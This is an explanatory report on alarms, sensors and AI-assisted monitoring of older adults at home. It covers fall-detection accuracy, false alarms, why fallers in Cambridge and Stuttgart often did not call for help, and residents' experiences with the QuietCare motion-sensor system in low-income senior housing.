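# Safety monitoring of older adults at home: false alarms, refusal, dignity and the design of AI caretakers

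## Home monitoring and the terms used to judge it

Home monitoring of older adults uses alarms, sensors and cameras to detect when a person at home needs help, and to bring that help. The equipment ranges from a button on a neck cord to a radar unit on the bedroom wall. Families, housing providers and care homes buy it. In this report, "resident" means the older adult being monitored, whether in a private home, senior housing or a care home.

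Falls are the usual reason for installing home monitoring. About 30 percent of people over 65 and 45 percent of those over 80 fall at least once a year, according to *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018), a review of how researchers test fall detectors. Only about six percent of these falls break a bone, and difficulty getting up again is more common. *Concept of the term long lie* (Kubitza, Schneider and Reuschenbach, 2023) reports that 78 percent of people aged 65 and over who fall need help to get off the floor, and that almost half of falls happen when the person is alone. Families also want to hear about slower changes, such as a parent who has stopped cooking or who keeps getting up at night.

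### What each device records and misses

A call alarm is a pendant, cord or button that the resident must activate to summon help. Telecare is the wider service of alarms and sensors in the home, linked to a remote centre whose staff respond to them. The call alarm's weakness is that it depends on the resident to activate it. Broadley and colleagues cite studies in which 80 percent of fallers did not or could not do so. The industry has responded with passive monitoring, meaning sensing that needs no action from the resident.

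| Device | Records | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Call alarm | A press or a pull | Any emergency in which the resident cannot or will not press |
| Wearable (watch, pendant, phone) | Movement of the body, sometimes pulse | Everything while it lies on the charger; soft falls |
| Motion and door sensors | Movement in a room; a door or cupboard opening | Posture, cause, and which of two people moved |
| Bed sensor | Presence in bed, restlessness, breathing, heart rate | Anything outside the bed |
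| Radar | Position, posture and breathing, also in the dark | Rooms without a unit |
| Depth camera | Distance to each surface, hence body shape and posture | Whatever furniture hides or the lens does not cover |
| Ordinary camera | A full picture, often with sound | The same blind spots, and much of what happens in the dark |
| Microphone | Footsteps, speech, a thud or a cry | Silent events |

Wearables go wherever the resident goes, but only if the resident puts them on. Kadem, Masri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 48 studies in *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* and report that people with dementia may forget the device, take it off or resist it. Batteries also run down, and straps irritate the skin. Only three of the 22 real-world fall studies that Broadley and colleagues examined reported how long people wore the device, with averages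 of 8.1, 14.2 and 24 hours a day. Fixed sensors don't need the resident's cooperation, but they cover only the space in front of them, and none of the studies of fixed sensors reported how much of the day people spent there.

Older adults sometimes object to radar and depth cameras, which engineers often present as the private option because neither takes a photograph. The review *Sensor-Based Technologies for the Detection of Unwanted Loneliness in Older Adults* notes that older adults find audio and video more intrusive than simple environmental sensors. But in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues, 2025), participants reacted so badly to descriptions of sensors that produce any outline of the body, by heat, depth or radio, that the engineers switched to a type of radio sensor that makes no image.

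### From a sensor reading to a person at the door

*A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* describes how a phone can detect a fall and send an alert. Software on the phone divided the motion signal into five-second clips and analyzed only those with an impact above 2 g, twice the acceleration of gravity. A statistical model then estimated the probability that each of these clips contained a fall, and the phone sent an alert if the probability was high enough. Participants reported 37 real falls over 2,070 days of recording, and the system detected 27 of them.

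Six of the ten missed falls never reached the 2 g threshold, either because the person was not carrying the phone (confirmed in one case) or because little of the impact reached it. The other four passed the threshold, but the model did not classify them as falls. Three of these people had dropped to one knee, and one was already kneeling. A designer could catch more of these falls by lowering both the threshold and the model's cutoff, but this would also cause more alerts when somebody drops into an armchair.

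Other systems learn a resident's routine and flag departures from it, such as no movement in the kitchen by mid-morning. These systems can produce a false alarm, which is an alert sent when the resident did not need help, even when their readings are correct. For example, a woman who stays in bed until noon with a novel may have departed from her routine without needing help.

An alert starts the response chain, the sequence of people whom the system or the telecare centre contacts. The resident is usually contacted first, through a loudspeaker or a phone call, then a relative or neighbour if nobody answers, and then an ambulance. Each link takes time and needs someone who notices the message, believes it and can get through the front door. Detector research provides little evidence about this chain. In 18 of the 22 studies in Broadley and colleagues' review, the researchers ran their software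 on recordings, so no alert reached anyone.

An AI caretaker is a system that watches over a person at home, interprets what it senses, and can speak, report or call for help. It would cover more of the sequence. Unlike a motion sensor, it could ask the resident what happened before contacting anyone else.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects. For the phone it was 27 out of 37, or 73 percent. Positive predictive value, which engineers also call precision, is the share of alerts that are real events; at 50 percent, there is one false alarm for every detected fall. The false alarm rate per resident per day measures how often a household will get false alarms, which the other two measures do not. It is the number of false alarms divided by the number of residents and by the number of days of monitoring.

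Developers have often preferred to report specificity, the share of harmless events that the system correctly ignores. This can make a system look better than it is, because an ordinary day contains so many harmless events that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, a specificity of 95.5 percent meant more than five false alarms an hour. The most promising method in that study detected over 80 percent of falls but produced a false alarm every two hours. Specificity also depends on what the researcher counts as a harmless event. Broadley and colleagues describe one study in which it rose from between 83 and 91 percent to at least 98 percent only because the researchers widened that definition.

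Laboratory results are even less reliable. Most developers have tested on young, healthy adults who fall on purpose in a safe place. When researchers ran 13 published methods on real falls, average sensitivity dropped from 91 to 57 percent and average specificity from 99 to 83 percent. But real falls take a long time to collect. If each person falls once every three years, recording 100 falls takes about 100,000 person-days. The median study in the review had nine participants and 17.5 falls, so the sensitivity measured in a single home trial is only a rough estimate.

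Alert fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many false alarms to stop responding. It also limits how much a detector's sensitivity helps in practice, although the measured sensitivity stays the same. A detector may catch nine falls in ten, but a resident who falls may still get no help if the daughter who receives the alerts has muted her phone.

An alarm can most plausibly change how long a resident stays on the floor after a fall. A "long lie" usually means an hour or more on the floor, but that threshold is a convention. Kubitza and colleagues found no standard definition across 22 studies. Some researchers set the threshold at five, ten or fifteen minutes, and others set no time and looked at whether the person could get up or fetch help. The harm grows with time and includes dehydration, hypothermia, pressure wounds, infection and muscle breakdown. In two hospital studies, patients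 had lain on the floor for an average of 18.8 hours and 1.9 days. Nearly all showed physical effects, and they spent 14 and 27 days in hospital respectively. In a study with an average of about two hours on the floor, effects were less common and the hospital stay averaged two days. Shortening a long lie does not prevent the fall itself, and *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* found no confirmed reduction in falls from detection systems in hospitals and care homes.

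### Privacy, autonomy and dignity

Technical papers tend to treat privacy as data security. Hartmann, Primc and Rubeis (2022), in *Lost in translation?*, reviewed 255 engineering and computer science articles on AI in the home and found the term "privacy" used for encryption, anonymous data and "unobtrusive" hardware. One project left sensors out of the bathroom to protect privacy, but its software used data from the other rooms to infer when the resident was in there.

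Hartmann and colleagues use the philosopher Beate Rössler's distinction between informational privacy, which is control over what others know about oneself, and decisional privacy, which is control over one's own choices and over who gets a say in them. Rössler's scheme also includes local privacy, a space of one's own to withdraw to. Encryption protects informational privacy against strangers, but it doesn't stop a son who has the password from reading that his mother was up at three and ringing to tell her to go to bed earlier.

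Behavioural autonomy is the freedom to act as one likes at home without having to explain oneself. A resident can lose it even if nobody looks at the data. Berridge (2021), a social work researcher who studies these systems, quotes a meal delivery client on the idea of a camera at home: "I'd be afraid to do anything because I know the camera's watching." Asked for an example, the client imagined going to the refrigerator for something not allowed on the diet. Here, informational privacy concerns who learns of the snack, decisional privacy concerns who decides on the diet, and behavioural autonomy concerns whether the client still opens the refrigerator.

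Hartmann and colleagues point out that with routine-based alerts, people who live without any help may still have to keep to the routine the software has learned, or the software will message their family. *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring*, an analysis of public payment for such systems in the United States, reports that gerontologists have compared this to life in an institution, where departing from the routine brings staff to the door.

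Dignity here means having the standing of a competent adult, whose body, habits and choices other people do not expose or manage without consent. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes how monitoring can harm dignity through what the data reveal about sex or bodily functions, and by making people feel they have a babysitter. Researchers rarely measure these harms and mostly rely on interviews. *Breathing Room in Monitored Space* (Berridge) draws on 49 long interviews with residents, relatives and staff in six low-income apartment buildings.

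Interviews reveal concerns that a questionnaire would leave out, but they do not show how common those concerns are, and the findings depend heavily on who is interviewed. Berridge describes a study of parents and their adult children in which one mother called motion sensors "terrible" and brought up the Gestapo, while her daughter expected that she "wouldn't mind any of it". All the adult children in that study underestimated how well their parents could understand the devices' basic functions. A relative's account of a resident's dignity is therefore weak evidence.

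### What people buy in 2026, and what they keep using

Kiplinger's *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home* is a buyer's guide from November 2026 that may earn commission on sales. It lists smartwatches with fall detection, wall-mounted radar that reports when someone has been on the floor too long, and a tabletop robot that plays games and gives medication reminders. It also cites surveys by AARP, the American association for older people. The share of people over 50 who use wearables rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 36 percent, though that includes watches and rings worn for exercise. The share of family caregivers who use remote monitoring rose from 13 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in 2025.

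Newer products sell an interpretation of the data they collect. Schlosser (2026), in *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families*, reports on a camera-free system that a former Microsoft executive built after his mother-in-law was hurt in a fall and told no one. The system gives families that information, but it also removes the option she had used, which was to keep the fall to herself. Black Enterprise's *'Checkwell Call' Is A Black-Owned Business That Uses AI To Address Challenges* (2026) describes a service in which an AI voice carries out the wellness check. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can hold a check-in call or turn a day of sensor readings into a few paragraphs for a relative. In the products that Kiplinger lists, radar, motion sensors and accelerometers still detect the fall.

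A device that someone buys may not work in their home. *How useful is AI for older adults?* (Green, 2026) reports AARP's finding that some products fail because of complicated setup, unclear instructions or homes that do not suit them.

Surveys of willingness have a different problem because they measure stated acceptance, which is what people say they would allow. They don't measure actual use, which is whether the device is still on, worn and answered months later. Of the 112 people Schoenfeld and colleagues surveyed, 80 percent said they would regularly share sensor data with a healthcare provider. Schoenfeld and colleagues also cite an estimate that fewer than five percent of older Americans have installed in-home sensors, although 60 percent know about them. Cost and lack of awareness explain part of that gap, so not all of it is refusal. The survey's participants were also unusually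 well educated, as 78 percent were college graduates.

Still, the answers suggest why people who agree to monitoring may later refuse it. The odds that someone would accept as many sensors as needed were 2.2 times higher for an imagined illness than for life in general. People were agreeing to monitoring for a time when they would be sicker, and a resident who feels well can postpone it for years. In the discussion sessions, the same participants insisted on being able to switch the monitoring off and worried that children who knew too much would bring up moving out. Berridge and colleagues similarly found that, among 825 respondents, comfort with monitoring depended on control options that products did not normally offer. Survey questions also do not convey what it is like to be woken by a false alarm.

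Use can also mislead, because a resident may have been pressured into it. Berridge found that families sometimes reopen a refusal repeatedly, moralise, or issue an ultimatum, and a sensor installed after an ultimatum still counts as adoption in the sales figures. The resident may then turn to evasion, which is anything a person does to escape monitoring, such as refusing the device, removing it, leaving it in a drawer, or changing habits so that they do not register. *Active subjects of passive monitoring* reports that residents of low-income housing adopted, refused, gave up or creatively "misused" the same system.

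## Call alarms among people over 90 in Cambridge

Fleming and Brayne followed 110 people over 90 for a year and recorded what they did after each fall (*Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, 2008). Most already had a call alarm, so the study shows how people use one when they need it after a fall.

The 90 women and 20 men were among the Cambridge residents whom researchers had recruited through general practices in the 1980s. Their median age was now 94. Sixty-two lived in ordinary homes, 19 in sheltered housing (flats with a warden on call) and 29 in care homes or long-stay wards. About a third had severe cognitive impairment, meaning a diagnosis of dementia or a score of 17 or less on a standard 30-point test.

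The researchers received weekly fall reports by post, and sometimes a phone call soon after a fall. A nurse then visited or rang to ask whether the person had got up without help, how long they had been on the floor and whether they had called anyone. Where possible, the nurse also asked a relative or carer. This method is better than asking people once at the end of the year, but it still relies on memory. Carers supplied most of the reports of long lies and may have understated the delay, so Fleming and Brayne think their figures are more likely to be too low than too high. They are more confident about who could get up, because anyone who couldn't was still on the floor when help came.

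### 143 falls and 28 calls for help

Sixty-six people fell a total of 265 times. The person was alone in 217 of these falls and could not get up without help in 176. In 143 falls the person was both alone and unable to get up without help, which is the situation a call alarm is meant for. An alarm was available in 141 of those falls. People used it in 28 and did not use it in the other 113, or 80 percent. "Available" is used broadly here and includes a pendant hanging on a chair and a bell on the far side of the bed.

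| Where the person fell | Alone, unable to get up, alarm available | Alarm not used | Long lies, with or without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary home | 36 | 28 (78%) | 16 |
| Sheltered housing | 39 | 23 (59%) | 17 |
| Care home or hospital | 66 | 62 (94%) | 7 |
| All | 141 | 113 (80%) | 40 |

Care homes raise the overall share of falls with no call, because almost nobody there rang the bell, though most people were off the floor within the hour anyway. Without care homes and hospitals, the share drops to 68 percent (51 of 75). The falls in ordinary homes and sheltered housing matter more, because they led to 33 of the 40 long lies.

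In 37 of the 38 long lies that happened when an alarm was available, the person did not use it. In the other, a care home resident took over an hour to crawl round her bed to the bell, so the delay came before the call. One more of the 28 falls with a call may have led to a long lie, but nobody could establish how long that person had been on the floor. A third of the falls without a call ended in a long lie. This comparison somewhat overstates the alarm's benefit, since the people who used it were those who could reach the button and remember what it was for.

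The 80 percent is also a share of falls, not people. Most fallers fell more than once, so a few frequent fallers could have shifted the figure substantially. Other small groups behave differently. In *Fall incidents unraveled*, a video study of 26 falls by three frail older people, the fallers used an alarm after 14 falls and didn't after five. When they called, they did so after 70 seconds on average, and staff took another eight minutes to respond.

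### Why people did not call

Fleming and Brayne sorted people's explanations for not calling for help by how far each person got toward calling. They did not count how many of the 113 falls each reason explains. Some of the people they quote eventually got up alone, so their falls probably aren't among the 113.

One participant did not want an alarm because a niece next door would hear a bang on the wall. A daughter said her mother refused a pendant because she thought it would keep going off by mistake. The mother's flat had emergency pull cords in each room, and she often left the kitchen or bathroom light off for fear of pulling the wrong cord. Moving around in the dark must have made a fall more likely.

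Her worry was reasonable. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* covers 216 Czech users of emergency devices, who generated 4,409 alarms, nearly all by pressing the button. Fifty-five percent of the alarms were accidental, and 17 percent required the monitoring centre to intervene. In TheSeniorList.com's *2026 Medical Alert Device Usage Report*, a survey by an American review site, nearly half of alarm owners had had a false alarm. One owner's cats had twice brought paramedics by walking across the device.

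But few people without an alarm give this as their reason. Only nine percent of the 909 Americans over 65 in that survey had an alarm, the same share as in 2023. Of the rest, 49 percent said they had no health concerns, 32 percent said they did not feel old enough, and five percent mentioned false alarms. Nißen and Prinz (2025), in *Beyond Safety*, describe a grandfather who refused the classic red button because he thought it would mark him like a dog tag. Prinz works for a company that sells emergency watches as an alternative to that button, so he has an interest in the story, though it fits the survey. Refusing to own an alarm explains very little in Cambridge, because only two of the 143 falls happened without one.

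Some participants had a call alarm but did not always wear it. One kept the pendant on the back of a chair and said, "I don't have to wear it yet." Another took theirs off for bed and put it on the bedside table, then lost their balance while undressing and could not reach it. They lay there all night, until someone delivering a newspaper heard them through the doorbell intercom.

Most surveys find that few people who have an alarm wear it all the time. Heinbüchner, Hautzinger and colleagues (2010), in *Satisfaction and use of personal emergency response systems*, interviewed 52 subscribers in and around Stuttgart. Seven wore the button day and night, and 14 never wore it when alone at home. The subscribers rated the service 90 out of 100 on average, but their satisfaction did not predict whether they wore the button. In the 2026 American survey, which had only about 80 alarm owners, 18 percent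 wore the device all the time. Sixty-four percent took it off to wash and 39 percent to sleep.

These figures are self-reported, and the answers depend on how people are asked. Telecare Aware, an industry news site, reported a survey in which over two-thirds of clients said they wore the alarm most or all of the time, but under eight percent wore it at all times. It also cited a 2003 telephone survey of 200 Scottish clients, in which 21 percent were wearing the alarm when the phone rang. By contrast, 26 of the 30 Canadian subscribers in *Purchasing and Using Personal Emergency Response Systems (PERS)* said they wore it all the time at home.

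Smartwatches record how long they are worn, so studies don't have to rely on participants' memory. In *Longitudinal and Combined Smartwatch and Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2025), 47 older adults, some of them cognitively impaired, wore a watch for 21 hours a day over four weeks. They received training at the start and a survey every day. Use was less consistent in *Feasibility and acceptability of an in-home digital device health and activity assessment* (2025), a pilot in South Texas. Participants wore the watch on 49 to 98 percent of days, and about half did not consistently wear it in bed.

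Participants in *Real-World Health Monitoring Using Wrist-Worn Wearables in Community-Dwelling Older Adults in China* (2026) got help with setup and brief reminders for two weeks, and were then left alone. Many kept wearing the watch, but how much they wore it varied greatly. A mother whose son buys her a watch will probably get this sort of support or less, so the 21 hours a day is a poor guide to how long she will wear it.

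Some people were wearing their alarm when they fell but chose not to press it. One person who fell while picking up a letter wanted to get up alone and said, "It makes me annoyed if I have to have help." A man fell backwards after washing his feet, fell again while pulling himself up by the sink, and still did not press his alarm because he "didn't need to". A woman who fell in the bathroom did not press hers "for fear of being taken into hospital". She spent a quarter of an hour shuffling to the sitting room, where she could pull herself up on an armchair.

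The Stuttgart study by Heinbüchner and colleagues suggests that such choices are common. Of 13 subscribers who had recently fallen at home alone and stayed on the floor for more than five minutes, 11 did not press the alarm, and eight said this was because they wanted to manage by themselves. Confusion is an unlikely explanation because the study excluded people with severe cognitive impairment. Aged Care Guide's *Personal alarms lift confidence, but not in bed* summarises a large Australian survey in which some users hesitated because they "did not want to bother anyone".

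These people need more than better instructions. Someone who has got up from the floor before has some reason to expect to do it again, and succeeding shows them and their family that they can still cope alone. The fear of hospital has a basis too. In Cambridge, 53 people had at least one fall after which they could not get up, and 24 of them went into hospital because of a fall during the year. Of the 38 in this group who were not already in care, 15 had moved into care by the end of the study. A woman of 94 who doesn't press her alarm may be trying to stay out of a care home, and a quarter of an hour on the floor can seem worth it to her.

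More recent services give her some grounds for the same fear. For *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service*, Zoellick, Lech and colleagues (2025) gave 181 people in and around Berlin an alarm necklace and motion sensors for a year. Twenty-two alarms were emergencies in which the person needed help, and 14 of those ended in a hospital stay.

In *Feasibility and Acceptability of an Integrated Digital Fall-Management Program for Older Adults*, Milani, Mulcahy and colleagues (2026) evaluated an American program that combined a smartwatch with advice on preventing falls. Emergency medical technicians answered the watch's alerts and judged what each one needed. Participants had 35 percent fewer hospital admissions than matched patients outside the program, but about 50 percent more emergency department visits for falls, though that increase could be due to chance. The comparison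 is weak because the two groups had different insurance and participants had chosen to join. If the results hold, a resident who dreads being taken to hospital by ambulance is right to expect it, though she may be less likely to be admitted.

People who wait before calling for help cannot tell in the first ten minutes whether they will manage to get up alone. Twelve of the 20 people who had a long lie in Cambridge also had a fall-related hospital admission that year. Serious injury may explain both, since a broken hip keeps a person on the floor and also puts them in hospital. But some of those who did not call for help because they wanted to avoid hospital may have ended up there in worse condition.

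Some people had an alarm but did not get help through it. One man's pendant did not work because of a power cut the day before, so he got himself into an armchair and waited a couple of hours for his carer. A woman who fell on the pavement assumed her alarm had no signal there and sat at the kerb until a driver stopped. A carer found another woman confused on the floor. She thought she had set off her alarm, but she had not.

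### Cognitive impairment and the case for automatic detectors

Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that clearly predicted a long lie. Of the 24 fallers with severe impairment, 13 had at least one long lie, compared with seven of the other 42. After adjustment for age, sex and mobility, their odds were about eight times higher, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to 31. Fleming and Brayne think the most impaired people are probably the least likely to summon help. They did not report how often people with and without impairment pressed the alarm, so this is an inference.

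They concluded that automatic detectors could shorten the time this group spends on the floor. They also proposed more frequent checks on care home residents with dementia and training in how to get up, and they warned against substituting telecare for hands-on care.

Automatic detection suits people who want help and cannot ask for it. In *It Is Always on Your Mind*, a focus group study of one such detector, a participant said that people with Parkinson's disease often freeze when they fall and won't press any buttons. Another participant's sister was so shocked by a fall outdoors on a frosty night that she forgot she had an alarm. But many people in Cambridge and Stuttgart who didn't call for help had other reasons, and automatic detection affects each reason differently.

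| Why the person did not call | Detector worn on the body | Detector fixed in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Froze, forgot, was confused or could not reach the button | Removes the reason, if worn | Removes the reason |
| Was not wearing the alarm | Changes nothing | Removes the reason in rooms that have a unit |
| Alarm had no power or signal | Changes nothing, unless it has its own battery and mobile connection | Changes nothing |
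| Saw no need for an alarm, or feared setting it off by mistake | Changes nothing, and may add accidental alarms | Overrides the person, if someone else has it installed |
| Wanted to get up alone | Overrides the person | Overrides the person |
| Feared hospital | Overrides the person | Overrides the person |

A worn detector has an obvious weakness for the group Fleming and Brayne had in mind, because the wearer may need help to use it. Dobson, Bassett and Hugo tried alarm watches in Wales with a group that included people with dementia. The wearers often needed prompting or help to put the watch on and charge it, and some returned it because it made them anxious. In the four-week study, people with cognitive impairment kept a watch on for 21 hours a day, but they had researchers supporting them. Someone living alone with dementia may have nobody to do that.

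The Berlin necklace combined a button with an automatic fall sensor, so its trial comes close to testing the idea. Only six percent of the people the insurers invited replied. Half of the year's 1,897 alarms were accidental, and the equipment triggered most of those itself. Zoellick and colleagues found no effect on emergency contacts or hospital admissions, but they did not measure time spent on the floor, which Fleming and Brayne hoped to reduce.

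Better accuracy would cut the accidental alarms, but even a perfect detector that raised the alarm at once would have reported the woman shuffling towards her armchair and the man by the sink. It would also have reported all 143 falls in which someone was alone and could not get up, although in at least 93 of them the person was off the floor within the hour. Waiting before raising the alarm would give people time to get up by themselves, but a person who has frozen would spend longer on the floor.

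From outside, the two can look the same for the first few minutes. A resident who fears hospital more than staying on the floor can still evade an automatic system, for example by taking off the necklace. One resident of American senior housing moved along the floor to avoid triggering the sensor.

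## Motion sensors in low-income senior housing

The resident who moved along the floor lived in one of six apartment buildings in an American city where Clara Berridge, a social work researcher, studied a passive monitoring system called QuietCare. A large non-profit organisation owned the buildings, which were "independent living" residences where older people on low incomes run their own households in subsidised flats. The organisation had offered QuietCare for six years when the study began, so it had long since dealt with the early problems of a new system. About 98 percent of the residents offered QuietCare declined it.

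Cost and lack of awareness explain little of this. A subsidy kept QuietCare's fee between $5 and $15 a month, and social workers promoted the system to residents in person. It did not use a camera, and residents did not have to wear or press anything.

### Five sensors and a call centre

Berridge, Chan and Choi (2019), in *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values*, list five linked sensors in each flat: one each at the bathroom, bedroom, apartment and refrigerator doors, and one for temperature. The system compared a resident's movements with that person's own norm, and relatives and social workers could look up any changes. Some readings also set off an alert, for example if the resident had not come through the bedroom door in the morning. eWeek's *Wireless Sensors Aim to Help Seniors Live Independently* lists other triggers: more than an hour in the bathroom, many more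 bathroom trips than usual, and a very hot or very cold home.

Each of these conditions can have a harmless cause.

| Condition for an alert | What might be wrong | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No movement through the bedroom door in the morning | A fall or illness in the night | A lie-in, or a night in a living-room chair |
| No exit from the bathroom within a set time | A fall in the bathroom | A long bath |
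| No movement anywhere for a set period | A collapse | A nap, or nobody at home |
| Many more bathroom trips than usual | An infection | A visitor |
| Very hot or very cold flat | Broken heating | A resident who likes it that way |

None of the five sensors could detect a fall. The software treated a lack of movement as a sign of trouble, so it could not distinguish a resident who had collapsed from one asleep in an armchair, and a resident who fell but kept moving appeared active. The sensor on the apartment door could not show whether anyone was home, because the door opens the same way for a tenant leaving and a visitor arriving.

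After an alert, staff at a telecare centre rang the resident. If that failed, they rang the family's emergency contacts, and if they could not reach anyone, they sometimes called the emergency medical services. Escalating when nobody answers makes sense if the resident is unconscious, but if she has gone out for the day and her daughter is in a meeting, it can send an ambulance to an empty flat.

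### Who had the system and who gave interviews

Twenty-three residents had QuietCare at the time of the study. Berridge invited 15 of them to an interview, and all agreed. She left out four who had a serious illness or dementia and four who spoke neither English nor Korean. Eight more residents had given up the system in the previous twelve months. Five agreed to an interview. The other three, two Chinese Americans and one Korean American, refused, and social workers explained why they had given up the system.

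Berridge also interviewed 11 emergency contacts, nearly all of them relatives, and the ten staff members who dealt with the system. She interviewed eight of the staff twice, before and after meeting the residents and relatives, which brought the total to 49 interviews with 41 people. Eleven of the 20 residents were immigrants. All 20 had several chronic conditions and incomes below $36,120.

The interviews excluded users with dementia, who were among the people Fleming and Brayne hoped automatic detectors would help. All 20 residents interviewed had the system or had once had it, so the reasons of the 98 percent come mainly from social workers, whose job was to persuade them. Some relatives were also left out because the residents did not want to burden them with a request for an interview.

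Of the 31 people known to have had QuietCare during the year, eight gave it up. Such figures exist only because residents could refuse the system. eWeek reports that St. Therese Homes of New Hope, a non-profit senior living community, had installed it in all its apartments, and quotes the chief executive comparing it to an extra night light.

Many people who kept QuietCare valued the peace of mind it gave them. The social workers said the English-speaking and US-born residents who took it had fallen before and hoped it would help. But no user Berridge interviewed said it had helped in an emergency.

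The lack of any rescue among so few users is weaker evidence against QuietCare than it sounds. If the system had rescued one user in ten, a random sample of 20 would still include no rescued person about one time in eight. The sample was also not random. It left out people who were too ill for an interview, and they may have been the most likely to have needed an ambulance. QuietCare may well have been able to save someone, but the residents had to weigh the trouble it caused them every week against a rescue that none of them had yet experienced.

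### How residents changed their behaviour

*Active subjects of passive monitoring* describes residents who changed their habits to avoid setting off the system, such as by hurrying out of the bathroom before the time limit or avoiding a recliner. Someone who falls asleep in a living-room chair and stays there until morning does not pass through the bedroom door, and that alone could prompt a call.

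These adjustments are small, but a resident makes them every day, and some work against the system's purpose. The bathroom rule existed to bring help to people who had fallen there, but rushing on a hard, possibly wet floor probably makes a fall more likely.

After falling, the resident moved along the floor, and the sensors registered this as activity rather than a long period of stillness. In Cambridge, people who wanted to get up alone could leave the button unpressed. QuietCare had no button, so a resident who wanted to keep a fall private had to avoid triggering an alert while still on the floor. This resident was conscious, able to move, and knew enough about the alert rules to get round them. Someone with a broken hip could not have done the same, so this kind of evasion defeats the system only when the resident is well enough to have a view about who should come.

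*Active subjects of passive monitoring* traces many of these problems to alert rules that designers based on assumptions about how older people live. A person who sleeps in a bed, gets up at a regular time and doesn't linger in the bathroom will rarely trigger an alert. In the University of Washington's *Older adults want more say in companion robots, AI and data collection* (2023), Berridge objects that the monitored person can't depart from routine "like younger adults can, without triggering an intervention."

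*Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring* cites an earlier warning by Weber and colleagues that monitored people will "normalize" their behaviour and so lose some of their freedom to be nonconformist. Some QuietCare residents did change their behaviour in this way, although the interviews do not establish how many.

When residents change their behaviour to avoid false alarms, the system also looks better than it is. A resident who hurries in the bathroom and stops using the recliner will set off fewer false alarms, and an operator who counts alarms will see an improvement. The software's model of a normal day may then be based partly on the resident's efforts to avoid triggering it.

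One resident, by contrast, kept the heat high because she liked the calls. Each call would usually be counted as a false alarm, but for her they were the best part of the service. A better temperature rule would have eliminated the false alarms and, with them, the calls she enjoyed. *Active subjects of passive monitoring* calls behavior like hers creative "misuse" and points out that staff and families mostly cared about safety and efficiency, while residents cared about safety, privacy, control and having someone to talk to.

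### What a false alarm cost

Berridge and colleagues say the false alarms were frequent but give no rate. Much of the burden fell on the residents' families. The telecare centre rang daughters and sons at night or at work, and some drove a long way to check on a parent who was fine.

According to a social worker, the parents, not their children, asked for the system to be removed: "Please let me go. I did not want to bother them." The calls particularly distressed women who had spent their lives looking after younger relatives and did not want to become the one who needed care. Older people often hope that a monitor will spare their children worry, which is one of its main selling points, but here it woke the children up. Chinese and Korean American residents were especially likely to end the service immediately after a false alarm had disturbed their family.

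The most damaging incident happened to a Korean-speaking resident who was out when the system sent an alert. Nobody reached her, the emergency crew broke down her door, and the building superintendent told her she would have to pay for it. She thought this was unfair, since she had done nothing wrong, but she did not speak enough English to argue, so she said nothing and left. She cancelled QuietCare. Two years after the incident, she still became visibly upset when she described it.

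Everyone involved may have followed the rules. The sensors correctly registered no movement, the operator correctly noted that nobody answered, and a crew that suspects someone is dying behind a locked door has good reason to break it. A key within easy reach would have saved the door but wouldn't have prevented the embarrassment. In an apartment building the neighbours can see who the ambulance has come for, and Berridge and colleagues describe intense embarrassment in every resident who had an emergency crew arrive after a false alarm.

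A false alarm rate does not measure what happens in the response chain after an alert. It counts a false alarm that ends when the resident answers the phone and says she is fine the same as one that ends with someone breaking down her door.

Even an ordinary check-in call could frighten residents who spoke little English. Operators began every call in English, apparently to save time and money, because the interpreting service charged for its use and many calls went unanswered. If a resident answered in another language, the operator looked up her preferred language or listened for her to name it, then brought in an interpreter by phone. Sometimes operators called a relative to translate instead, as the son of a Hindi-speaking resident explained.

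One social worker said that a sudden English voice scared her Russian-speaking clients, including some who had lived in the country for about 20 years. A Chinese-speaking colleague taught residents to repeat the word "Chinese" until the operator understood. A Chinese resident doubted that she could do this in an emergency: "When stressed, you forget everything so you speak Chinese." The call was supposed to establish whether she needed help, but even if she was on the floor and in shock, she would first have had to name her language in English.

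### How staff persuaded residents and what they left out

The buildings' social workers, six women who also helped residents obtain public services, promoted QuietCare. Many spoke the residents' languages and had immigrated themselves. They held information meetings in Korean, Chinese, Russian and English and approached residents individually. Berridge's dissertation, *Decision Making and Use of Remote Monitoring Technology*, reports that supervisors pressured the social workers to get people to adopt the system, and that this pressure carried over into their negotiations with residents.

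A Chinese-speaking social worker said that her Chinese clients did not like the system but took it because she had promoted it, it cost only five dollars, and they did not want to give her a hard time. A resident who accepts the system to please someone she depends on may also be the first to give it up when it starts calling her son.

The social workers chose their words carefully when describing the sensors. "We cannot say there's an image, we cannot say we are monitoring," one said, laughing at how few words that left her. After some trial and error, they settled on comparing the sensors to the automatic doors at the building entrance, which open when a sensor detects someone approaching. The comparison describes the hardware accurately and probably reassured people who feared a camera, but it leaves out that the system records when somebody goes to the bathroom and alerts social workers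 when the pattern changes.

Staff also kept information from residents after installation. In the 2016 paper on privacy in the same buildings, Berridge found that staff who followed up on an alert chose not to tell the resident why. They worried that the resident would feel spied on and become dissatisfied with the system, and they knew that many users did not understand how much it recorded and would be alarmed to find out.

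The second reason is hard to reconcile with informed consent. Staff who know that a feature would alarm a resident also know that she did not agree to it with a clear idea of what it was. By staying silent, they avoided alarming residents but kept them from making a better-informed decision about whether to continue. The silence could also spoil ordinary contact, because a resident who mistakes a response to an alert for a friendly visit may wonder about all the other visits if she later learns the truth.

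The social workers do not deserve all the blame. They believed in residents' independence, but the organisation also expected them to manage risk, and they sometimes had nothing better than sensors to offer. One recalled an angry Russian-born resident who demanded to know why a neighbour in need had been offered sensors instead of a home aide. The neighbour did not qualify for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, and could not afford an aide.

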